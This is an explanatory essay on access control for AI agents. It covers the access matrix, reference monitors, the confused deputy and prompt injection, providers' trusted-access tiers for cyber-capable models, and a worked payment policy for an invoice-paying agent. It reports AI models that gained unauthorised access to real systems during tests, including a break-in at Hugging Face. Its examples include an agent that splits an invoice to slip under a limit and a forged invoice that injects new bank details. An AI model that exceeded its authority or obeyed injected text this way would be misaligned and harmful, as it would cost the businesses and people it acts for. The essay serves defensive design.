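# Using access control to contain questionable AI activity

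## The basic ideas of access control

Access control is the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what to which resource. For example, it lets a payroll clerk, but not a visitor on the office wifi, open the salary file, and it lets a phone app use the camera only after the phone's owner agrees. Engineers worked out most of the basic ideas in the 1960s and 1970s, when people began sharing large computers. Personal computers, websites and cloud services use the same ideas with fairly little change.

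*Protection* (Lampson, 1971) described the original motive for access control as keeping one user's malice or error from harming other users, whether by destroying their data, reading it without permission or hogging the machine. It added that the reasons are just as strong for protecting programs from one another. An AI agent is an unusual kind of program in which an AI model uses tools and chooses its own steps towards a goal. It takes its goal in ordinary language and acts with somebody's authority, which may include reading a company's files or spending its money.

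For example, a company's accounts department might use such an agent to read supplier invoices, check them against purchase orders (the company's records of what it ordered and at what price) and pay registered suppliers up to $500 a payment and $5,000 a day. Larger payments need approval, which means explicit consent from a person, in this case the finance manager. A task's scope is the targets, actions and limits that a person has authorised for it.

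Questionable activity is any action by a user or a model that exceeds what somebody authorised or looks like misuse, whether or not harm has followed. It can come from three sources:

- A user misuses the model. An employee tells the accounts agent to pay a friend's firm for work that nobody did.
- The model exceeds its scope, with no bad intent on anyone's part. Under an instruction to clear the backlog by evening, the agent splits a $1,200 invoice into three payments of $400.
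- Outside text misdirects the model. A forged invoice contains a line announcing new bank details for a supplier and telling the reader to update them.

The research literature covers these threats unevenly. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) review 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. Their list of adversaries includes careless and malicious users, attackers who control a web page or email, and compromised sub-agents, but not an agent that oversteps unprompted. They do assume throughout that a model is unreliable about what it is authorized to do.

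### The access matrix

Lampson's model has three components. Objects are the things that need protection, such as files. Domains are contexts with their own powers, such as a user's login session or a running program. The access matrix has a row for each domain and a column for each object, and each cell lists the domain's rights over the object. Anderson's 1972 report for the US Air Force, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, used a similar matrix but called the party in each row a "subject", a term still in use. Objects are now often called "resources".

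If A[s, o] is the set of rights in the cell for subject s and object o, then a request by s to perform operation r on o succeeds only when r is a member of A[s, o]. An empty cell means refusal. Part of the company's matrix might look like this:

| Subject | Invoices | Purchase orders | Supplier register | Payment service | Accounts agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts agent | read | read | read | pay registered suppliers, up to $500 a payment and $5,000 a day | |
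| Accounts clerk | read | read | read | | instruct |
| Finance manager | read | read | read, write | owner, pay, approve larger payments | control |
| Supplier | submit | | | | |

The agent has both a row and a column because subjects can act on other subjects. Lampson gave rules for changing the cells as well as for reading them. A domain with "control" over another can remove rights from the other's row, so the finance manager can remove the agent's right to pay. The "owner" of an object can add rights anywhere in the object's column. A domain can also copy one of its own rights to another domain, but only if the right has a mark called the copy flag. Lampson noted that without this restriction, nothing would stop a faulty subordinate program from giving access away. None of the agent's rights in the table has the copy flag.

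He acknowledged that these rules cannot prevent a subordinate domain from cooperating with an independent third one, and he gave cheating on a test as an example.

### Authentication and authorisation

The matrix is useful only if the system can tell which row a request belongs to. It does this through authentication, which Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, define as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request. Their glossary defines authorising as granting a party access to something. People frequently confuse the two, partly because logging in often seems to do both at once.

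Lampson illustrated authentication with an idealised system of processes that communicate only by messages. If process 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9. The system adds the first number, and the sender cannot alter it. The number need not be secret, because knowing it does not help anyone send messages as process 6389.

Suppose the accounts agent requests a payment of $2,000 and attaches a valid token, a digital credential that states what its holder may do and for how long. The payment service can be certain that the request came from the accounts agent, but it should still refuse the payment until the finance manager approves, because the request is authenticated but not yet authorised. As Surapani and colleagues put it, knowing which agent sent a request does not establish that the agent may perform the action for that person or task.

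### Five ways to organise permissions

A permission is a rule that allows a named party to perform a named operation on a named resource. It corresponds to one entry in the matrix. Few systems store the whole matrix, since most of its cells are empty. Most store only the filled cells, grouped by column or by row. The models below differ partly in how they group the entries and partly in who may change them.

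Storage by column gives each object an access control list, which names the parties that may use it. If the object's creator may edit the list, the control is discretionary, as with file sharing on most office computers. Users can grant access without waiting for an administrator, which is convenient but also weakens the control. A program usually runs with all the rights of the person who started it, so a malicious program can give away access to anything that person could share.

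Under mandatory access control, a central authority rather than the owner decides who can access data. The authority labels people and data, and the system applies fixed rules to the labels. Military classification is the standard example. Anderson wrote for the Air Force, which wanted people with Top Secret clearance, people with lower clearances and people with none to share one machine. Neither a careless owner nor a program acting in the owner's name can override the labels. But somebody has to label everything, and legitimate exceptions take time and paperwork.

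Role-based access control attaches permissions to jobs. A new clerk receives the clerk's role on the first day and loses it when they leave, which makes a workforce of thousands manageable. But roles are coarse. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) points out that they cannot express a rule that lets an agent use a dataset only on behalf of a specific user within a specific workflow. A "payments" role would let the accounts agent make payments no matter who had asked it to or why.

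Attribute-based access control computes each decision from facts about the subject, the resource, the action and the circumstances. The accounts agent's limits take this form naturally:

allow the payment if the payee is on the register, and amount ≤ $500, and (total paid today + amount) ≤ $5,000.

Rules like this can express far more than roles can. Their weakness, according to *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, is that each decision is made without considering the chain of accesses that makes up a piece of work. For example, the three $400 payments against one $1,200 invoice each satisfy the rule. The daily total partly solves this by adding some history to the decision, but only the history that the rule's author anticipated.

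Capabilities store the matrix by row. A capability is an unforgeable ticket, and presenting it proves that the holder may use the object it names, so the system does not need to look the holder up in a list. A holder can also pass on a ticket that grants less access than its own, which suits a chain of delegation. But once copies have spread, it is hard to find out who has one and harder to revoke them all.

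Real systems mix these models. A system's policy is the set of written rules it uses to decide whether to allow a request, refuse it or ask a person, whichever model the rules follow.

### The reference monitor

An access policy is effective only if programs cannot get around the check that enforces it. The standard solution, from Anderson's report, is the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user and the program may do. Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody has grounds for believing that it works.

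Anderson then showed how a commercial system of the day fell short. The Honeywell HIS 635 had a hardware register that kept each user's program inside its own stretch of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But programs relied on the operating system, GCOS III, for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with that check suspended, so the mechanism was not always invoked. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyze completely. Anderson thought the number of successful break-ins by testers was enough to show that the system was not tamper-proof.

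A language model makes a much worse reference monitor than GCOS III. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) consider a model that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time. An attacker can search for inputs that fall in the remaining 1%, and nobody can prove that the model will always enforce a rule, as engineers can for some conventional mechanisms. They doubt that provable defences can be built on such a model. It is still worth including rules such as "never pay more than $500" in the agent's instructions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) says such instructions lower the base rate of violations, but warns that an agent may ignore or misread them, or be manipulated into overriding them.

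The check therefore belongs at an enforcement point, a place outside the model where software can inspect a request and stop it. When the agent makes a tool call (a request to run a function, such as reading a file or sending a payment), software that the agent cannot alter compares the call with the policy.

Such a point should follow two principles from Saltzer and Schroeder. Least privilege means that a party gets only the permissions its task needs. The accounts agent needs to look up suppliers but not change their entries, so the matrix lets it read the register but not write to it. This stops at least the simplest version of the forged invoice with new bank details, even if nobody recognises the forgery. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. A check at login does not cover later payments, and a result saved in the morning is out of date if the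 finance manager removes the supplier from the register at noon.

### Application controls and system controls

Checks can sit at different levels of a computer system. Application controls govern accounts, tools and business operations. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a typical set for agents. Each agent has a list of permitted tools, and unlisted tools do not appear in the text the model receives. The controls also cap permissions at a level no inherited role can raise, set a quota for each tool, pause for human review, and compare the agent's actions with expected patterns before any change becomes final.

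System controls govern access to files, processes and network connections, and the operating system or the network enforces them. For example, a rule might let the agent's process read one directory and contact one address. A sandbox uses a set of such rules to create an isolated environment that limits what a process can reach.

Application controls and operating system controls each miss things the other can catch. An application control can work with concepts such as "supplier" and "$500", but it covers only requests made through the application. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* observes that an agent that can write and run code may write code that bypasses its own guardrails. Operating system controls cover that code too, because any program has to go through the operating system to open a file or a connection. But they can't distinguish a fraudulent payment from an honest one, because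 both appear as encrypted traffic to the bank.

Christodorescu and colleagues use agents that operate a web browser to show how much the choice of level matters. These agents often act through clicks and keystrokes, but a policy about clicks makes little sense, since the same click can post a comment or delete an account. Their example of a better choice is ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that applies its policies to the messages between browser and website. Whatever the agent clicked, the message shows the action in a form that a rule can refer to.

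### The confused deputy and prompt injection

Some failures occur even when every permission is set correctly. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes one in what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates other programs, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

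The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it used that right to carry out the user's request. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a given write. A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and is induced to use it by someone who lacks that authority.

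Tymshare first tried a patch, a system call that let a program "switch hats" between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy favoured capabilities instead. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, which both identifies the file and authorises the compiler to write to it. A user who has no capability for the billing file therefore cannot direct the compiler's output there.

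One agent in the company's access matrix is a possible deputy. The matrix gives the clerk no rights to the payment service, but the clerk may instruct an agent that can make payments. If the payment service checks only the agent's rights, the clerk in effect has those rights too.

Prompt injection produces a confused deputy using only text, which a model reads in a document, web page or tool result and wrongly treats as an instruction. The Record, a security news site, describes hidden words in a job applicant's CV that tell a screening system to approve the candidate for interview. The name recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody types a database command into a web form. Programmers can stop that attack by sending commands and data separately. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that the comparison is misleading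 because a language model doesn't separate instructions from data. The model receives its user's request and the contents of a document as one run of text and predicts what comes next. The NCSC prefers to call it an "inherently confusable deputy". ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* reports that the NCSC's expert thought it very possible, for this reason, that nobody will ever mitigate the attack completely.

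Developers also cannot simply train models to ignore all instructions in what they read. An agent learns to use a tool by reading its documentation, and the person who set the task often expects the agent to pick up further details while working. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to software that loads new code while running, which is useful and has been a security problem for decades. They distinguish a harmful injection from a helpful adjustment by where the text came from and how far it shifts the task. Current agents have poor ways to tell where an instruction came from.

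Hardy's remedy does not fully apply here, because it relied on a compiler whose code always used the right ticket for each file, but part of it may still be usable. If the payment tool accepts only supplier numbers from the register, not bank account numbers, then misleading text in an invoice cannot direct money to a new account. It can still trigger payments of up to $5,000 a day to suppliers already on the register.

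### Steps chosen at run time

The older models also assume that somebody can write down a program's permissions before it runs. A conventional service account, which is a login for software, runs a stable program against known resources, so an administrator can inspect the program to see what permissions it needs. An agent chooses its actions as it works, so the administrator has no finished program to inspect.

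Christodorescu and colleagues show how this affects least privilege with a small task for a browser agent. The user asks the agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, saying that the job is finished. The right policy lets the agent open issue 745 and write in its comment box, but touch nothing else in the user's session. That policy exists only once the user has typed the request. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the policy should change, because the agent no longer needs to write anything. By then the agent has also read the issue page, which strangers may have edited, so a system that works out the new policy from everything the agent has read relies partly on untrusted text. Wiping the agent's memory between tasks is secure but throws away useful context.

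The set of actions an agent can take also changes over time. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. When an operator adds a tool, or a tool's supplier rewrites its description, the agent may become able to do more even though its own code has not changed. Surapani and colleagues recommend fresh approval in such cases.

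Even a well-chosen set of permissions can allow harmful combinations of actions. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) notes that an agent with legitimate access can still retrieve information it doesn't need, or share it with the wrong outside tool. An agent that may read a database and send email, for example, can leak the database. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* concludes that access control can rule out categories of action but not sequences of them. This is true of most current products, and the paper's wording allows that narrower reading, but it is too strong as a general principle. The accounts agent's $5,000 limit is an access rule that depends on what the agent did earlier in the day. It is much harder to write a rule that depends on how information has moved through an agent's work than one that depends on a running total.

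## Deciding who may use which model

The accounts agent cannot pay invoices until the provider, the firm that runs the model for customers, lets the company use the model. Each provider has its own access matrix, with customers and staff in the rows and models in the columns. During 2026, the largest providers began to split these columns by function, letting almost anyone use a powerful model for ordinary work but reserving some of its functions for people they have checked.

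The rules are most developed for computer security, where a defender and an attacker may send the same request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who wants to fix the code or a thief who wants to break in. The wording doesn't reveal the sender's purpose, so OpenAI decided to consider who was asking as well.

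### Four levels of access

With open sign-up, a provider usually checks no more than contact details and, on a paid plan, a payment card. The user gets the general models with all their safeguards on. The argument for open sign-up is that most people want help with letters, spreadsheets or code and shouldn't have to show ID to get it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets these users review code, patch known issues, sort security alerts and look for flaws in source code they own. But Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on its general models block most cybersecurity work.

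When an account is verified, the provider knows which person or organisation is behind it. The provider then has someone to hold responsible and no longer has to guess at intent from the text alone. Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for security workers, has a tier for individuals called Daybreak Blue. According to OpenAI's help page, applicants must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a physical security key. OpenAI also considers their intended use and the risk, so passing the checks does not guarantee approval. For those approved, several models refuse fewer requests for defensive work, such as analysing malicious software.

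In a vetted programme, the provider examines the work more closely. Members are mostly organisations, and they can use models for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) and for writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. The provider can review each applicant individually because there are few members, but it mostly relies on members' word that they have permission to test a given system.

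Finally, a provider can refuse all outside access and keep a model for its own staff. This prevents customers from misusing the model and gives the provider time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra for several weeks while it strengthened protections. However, the model itself still poses a risk. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) notes that OpenAI had not yet released one of those models publicly.

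### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. According to the launch announcement, Claude Fable 5, the version for everyone, has classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for potential misuse. If a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. The same happens with attempts at distillation, or using a model's answers to train a competing one.

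Claude Mythos 5 is the same model without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic gave it to members of Project Glasswing, a group of about 150 organisations that defend important software. It also planned a version for selected biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber safeguards.

This arrangement has little effect on most users. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions never fell back to the older model. But a classifier decides which version responds, and it can only estimate whether a request is "related to cybersecurity", because that category has no exact boundary like a $500 payment limit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company therefore sets its classifiers to block many requests that it knows are probably harmless. These requests form a safety margin, so somebody who gets slightly past the classifier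 still doesn't reach the dangerous material. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model, which meant blocking more legitimate work.

Even a wide margin is no guarantee against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic's launch announcement says that outside testers found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of a bug bounty, but that the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent jailbreaks completely.

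### The trusted-access tiers in late 2026

Anthropic reorganised its programmes in October 2026, and OpenAI revised Daybreak several times between August and November. The tiers now look like this:

| Tier | Who may join | What it adds to open access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals of defensive work on several general models, but not on Astra |
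| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on Astra as well, the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber model, and GPT-6 Cyber after a separate approval |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Incident investigation, malware analysis, finding and confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks |
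| Anthropic: Specialized Access | A small group that Anthropic reviews together with the US government | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids, flight systems and bank transfers |

Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within a few days, according to Help Net Security, while reviews for Red Team Access may take a few weeks. Real-time blocks still stop Red Team members from taking actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, such as deploying ransomware.

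Astra shows how far a provider may separate access to a model from access to its riskiest functions. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released Astra, which it describes in the system card as the most capable model it has ever broadly deployed (OpenAI, 2026). Ordinary users get the model with standard safeguards, and OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to accounts it considers higher risk.

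The advanced cyber functions went first to a small group of testers. The group included the US government and companies in the trusted-access programme, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations (Fortune, 2026). *Path to Astra* said Daybreak Blue members would follow. In November they could still use Astra only with standard safeguards, and OpenAI's help page said the company was working on extending access to them. On 5 November OpenAI also released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers and planned to give the rest of that tier access over the following weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

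The companies' own tests suggest that the tiers make a large difference. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each of ten challenges that require a multistage cyber operation. Help Net Security gives the results:

- With no special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 runs at the first prompt.
- With Defense Access, they blocked 46 runs at some point and the other four succeeded.
- With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

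OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models complete advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completes 1.5% of them with ordinary access and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. The difference is small because approving an account for Blue removes only the filters around the model, and the model itself has learned to refuse. To get a model that carries out most of these requests, OpenAI had to train another one, GPT-5.6 Cyber, which completes 95.0%.

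Access can also stay off by default after approval, as it does with Daybreak. An organisation's administrators turn Daybreak on for particular people or projects, and for newer models a user must also turn it on for each request. This applies least privilege within an approved account, so a security engineer who asks for help with a spreadsheet does so under standard safeguards.

OpenAI forbids members from connecting Daybreak to products that serve their own customers. Otherwise an approved company could become a confused deputy, passing its privileges on to people OpenAI had never checked.

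### The June 2026 directive on foreign nationals

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to deny both models to every foreign national. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived on 12 June and covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

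The order can be written as an attribute-based rule that allows a request only if the user is not a foreign national. Applying this rule requires knowing the user's nationality, which an email address and a payment card do not establish. Many people also reach Claude through another company's app, and Anthropic may know nothing about them beyond what that company sends. Without knowing users' nationalities, Anthropic could either break the order or refuse everyone.

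The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the order was justified. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards, that Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about it, and that the National Security Agency then concluded that someone could remove the safeguards. David Sacks, a presidential adviser on technology, said Anthropic's chief executive had played down the problem and refused to fix it.

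Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and produced only routine defensive work. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the one exploit in Amazon's report. If those results are right, cutting off access to Fable denied attackers very little. Anthropic has the most to gain from these results, though it says US government testers also judged its safeguards extremely strong.

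Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide the next day. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change and said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, so resolving the dispute has inconvenienced programmers who had no part in it. Anthropic did not announce a nationality check, so a similar order might force the same choice again, at least for users with open accounts.

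### Stolen accounts, new accounts and suspension

Identity checks establish who opened an account, but someone else may be using it a month later. An approved login is worth stealing because it can give access to a model that refuses fewer requests. In one of OpenAI's published examples, GPT-5.6 Cyber agreed to write a tool that bypasses a Mac's password store and decrypts browser cookies, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused even with Daybreak Blue.

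This is why OpenAI requires individual members to have a physical security key. The secret stays on the device, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, points out that no phishing email can steal the key. Passkeys stored on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager do not qualify, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting page. Existing individual members had until 1 October 2026 to comply.

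Programs need a different protection because they usually sign in with an API key, a long password stored in software. Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to replace these keys at least every seven days, so a stolen one stops working within a week. From 15 December 2026 it no longer allows long-lived keys at all. OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses on an approved list, or allowlist, which makes a stolen key less useful elsewhere. None of these measures does much to stop a member who willingly enters a colleague's requests. Providers forbid sharing access in their terms, but they have to detect it from users' behaviour.

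Suspension is similarly weak at the open level, because a user whom the provider knows only by an email address can open another account with a new address. Identity verification ties the suspension to a person, which makes returning harder, though a banned user could still borrow or buy someone else's identity. A provider should therefore assume that some banned users have returned, and apply the safeguards on its open models to everyone.

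A provider can base a suspension on an easily checked fact about the account. OpenAI may withdraw Daybreak approval when a member removes the last qualifying security key or turns off the required account protection. The member loses only the extra access, keeps the ordinary account and its chats, and has to verify again to regain approval.

Suspected misuse is harder to judge. One request to find flaws in code is weak evidence, for the reason OpenAI gave in February. A series of requests is better evidence, particularly if a user keeps rewording a blocked request or turns to systems outside the work described in the application. Providers need stored records to see such a series. At the June launch, Anthropic required all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic to be retained for 30 days, to detect attacks spread across many requests and to find its own false alarms. It has since allowed some approved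 organisations to use its cyber programme with no retention while it builds a system that lets customers store the data themselves.

Providers also make mistakes. On its troubleshooting page, OpenAI apologises for a technical fault in its verification process, after which it removed Daybreak Blue from the affected individuals and told them to apply again. Its support staff cannot overrule a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. This secrecy may keep impostors from learning how to pass, but it means honest applicants cannot tell what to correct. OpenAI is more forthcoming about blocked requests. Users can send support the exact message, the time and the request's identifier for review.

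### The cost to legitimate defenders

These restrictions can hamper the victim of an attack, as Hugging Face found in July 2026. Its investigators wanted AI models to help analyse the intrusion, and the evidence consisted of attack commands, exploit code and traces of the attackers' control systems. SecureWorld reports that commercial models refused to process it because they could not distinguish someone examining an attack from someone carrying one out. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that they could run on their own machines. This also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive evidence in-house.

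OpenAI had launched its trusted-access pilot in February, so a security executive quoted by SecureWorld was overstating when he or she said that no leading provider offered a verified route for incident responders. But such a route is of limited use to someone who has not already joined it, and OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its programme only after the incident. The intruding agents carried out more than 17,000 recorded actions over a weekend, so even a review that takes "a few days" would finish too late. A company that expects to use AI in an emergency should therefore apply beforehand and keep a backup model that it can run itself.

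The problem extends beyond emergencies. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. Both companies have since widened their programmes, but Daybreak is not available in every region, and independent researchers cannot apply for Daybreak Red or join Anthropic's Red Team tier. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some researchers complain the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use downloaded models with the safeguards removed.

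### Access inside the company

Unlike customers, some of a provider's employees can access a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who copies the weights and has suitable hardware can run the model without the provider's classifiers or account checks, so one careless or dishonest employee could undo every tier described above.

The first protection is to reduce standing access, which is permission that stays in force whether or not anyone needs it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that since April the company has cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. That number includes both human and automated accounts, which is sensible because an intruder can use either. An engineer without standing access can request access for a particular job, and the permission should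 expire when the job ends.

Staff also use models with reduced safeguards, often for good reason. A tester cannot measure how well a model attacks computers if the model refuses to try. But OpenAI acknowledges that reducing safeguards adds risk from misaligned behaviour as well as from misuse. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models running without cyber safeguards had gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations. By the end of August it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which suggests that this had been possible. It also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of safety practices.

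For the most dangerous actions, a company can adopt a two-person rule, under which nobody can complete the action alone. One engineer might request a copy of the weights, and the system would release it only after a second engineer from another team approved. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this idea in 1975 as "separation of privilege". The rule protects against one stolen login or one bribed employee, but not against two people who cooperate or an approver who agrees without looking. Programs load the weights constantly during normal work, so requiring a second person's approval each time would be impractical. The rule suits rarer actions, such as exporting weights or turning off a safeguard. Anthropic's August account describes a second check on changes to infrastructure code, but the review is automated rather than done by a second person.

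### Open weights

Every account control in this section depends on requests passing through the provider's computers. When a developer publishes a model's weights, users can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer has no account to suspend, no record of requests and no classifier between the user and the model. Users can also retrain the model to refuse less. ThreatDown, a security vendor, told SecureWorld that it had found more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose makers labelled them free of guardrails, with 22 million downloads in 30 days. ThreatDown has a commercial interest in reporting such threats, and a download need not mean misuse, but these models are clearly easy to get.

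Nobody can reliably recall copies of an open-weight model, and capabilities pose the same problem once they spread. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 worldwide in June because it controlled access to the running model. The developer of an open-weight model could stop offering the download and close its own hosted service, but copies already on other people's disks would keep working. A company that runs such a model can still give its employees accounts and restrict what they do, but those rules bind only people who use that company's copy.

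The benefit of restricting a closed model therefore depends on how much more it can do than the best model an attacker can download. In February, OpenAI expected that many models with strong cyber skills, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available, and gave this as a reason to get its own models to defenders first. As the gap narrows, identity checks prevent less misuse, but defenders who fail the checks or have to wait for them still lose just as much time.

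## Setting what an agent may do

An approved account gives the company access to a model, but somebody still has to decide what the accounts agent may do. They do this with a grant, which is the set of permissions an agent receives for a task, along with their conditions and an expiry date. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes a grant from the tools an agent has. If the company connects an email tool so that the agent can receive invoices, the agent might also be able to email suppliers, even though nobody has authorised it to.

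### From the task to a list of effects

The policy writer should start with the task and list the resources it needs and the effects it will have. They can then sort the effects by how easily the company could reverse them and how far they reach, refuse everything not on the list, and only then write the rules. Listing effects is better than listing tools because one tool can have very different effects. For example, a tool that fills in web forms can search a library catalogue or file a report with the police.

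The accounts agent reads invoices, purchase orders and the supplier register, and it makes payments. It also needs a way to tell the clerk that an invoice looks wrong, which the access matrix left out. Without it, the agent can only pay a doubtful invoice or leave it unpaid.

| Effect | Can the company reverse it? | How far does it reach? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice, order or register entry | No, if an outside provider runs the model and has received the text | The company and its model provider | Allow, for current work only |
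| Flag an invoice for the clerk | Yes | One colleague | Allow |
| Pay on an order worth up to $500 | Only if the supplier returns the money | One supplier, a small sum | Allow within limits |
| Pay on a larger order | Only if the supplier returns the money | One supplier, perhaps a large sum | Ask the finance manager |
| Change a supplier's bank details | The entry, yes, but not payments already sent | Every later payment to that supplier | Refuse |
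| Email a supplier | No | People outside the company | Refuse |

The entry for bank details shows why it helps to think about effects. A wrong edit can send money to an account it may never come back from, even though the database field itself takes seconds to restore.

Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles from 1975, fail-safe defaults, is to refuse anything not explicitly allowed. They argued that people soon notice a mistake in a list of permissions, because it stops somebody from working, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed for a long time. The drawback is that the agent will sometimes stop at something harmless that nobody thought to list. The default already covers the two refusals in the table, but recording them shows the next person to edit the policy that they were deliberate.

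### The finished policy

The table translates into rules like these:

```
POLICY    accounts agent, version 1
OWNER     finance manager
EXPIRES   31 March 2027

DEFAULT   refuse

ALLOW     read invoice          if it is unpaid
ALLOW     read purchase order   if it is open
ALLOW     read register entry   if the supplier has an open order
ALLOW     flag invoice for the clerk

ON pay(order, supplier, amount):
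    REFUSE   if order is not open
    REFUSE   if supplier is not on the register
    REFUSE   if supplier is not the one named in the order
    REFUSE   if amount is zero or less
    REFUSE   if paid_on(order) + amount > price(order)
    ASK      finance manager if price(order) > $500
    ASK      finance manager if paid_today + amount > $5,000
    ALLOW    otherwise

If several lines apply, REFUSE overrides ASK, and ASK overrides ALLOW.
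```

This policy is based on the price of the whole order, so if the agent splits a $1,200 invoice into three payments of $400, all three go to the finance manager. The simpler rule in the first section checked only the size of each payment and would have allowed them. The policy also sends her a legitimate first instalment of $400 on a $1,200 order. This is a nuisance if the company often pays in instalments, and she may prefer a higher threshold.

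The policy uses the price on the order because the invoice comes from outside the company and the agent reports its contents. A misled agent could report a $1,200 invoice as $400. The order is the company's own record, and the agent can't change it. The agent supplies only an order number, a supplier number and an amount, which the software compares with records the agent doesn't control.

The total paid_today counts only payments that no person approved, since otherwise one approved payment of $6,000 would use up the agent's daily allowance. Both running totals include payments whose outcome is still unknown. Zhou and Zhang point out that a purchase may have gone through even though the request timed out, so an agent that treats the money as unspent may spend it twice.

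An approval also needs clear limits on what it covers. If the finance manager approves $1,200 for one supplier on Monday, that shouldn't let the agent pay the same supplier $1,200 on Tuesday. But Zhou and Zhang suggest that one approval can cover several tool calls when the calls carry out a single decision and its conditions still hold. The finance manager could therefore approve the $1,200 order once and let the agent pay it in three instalments.

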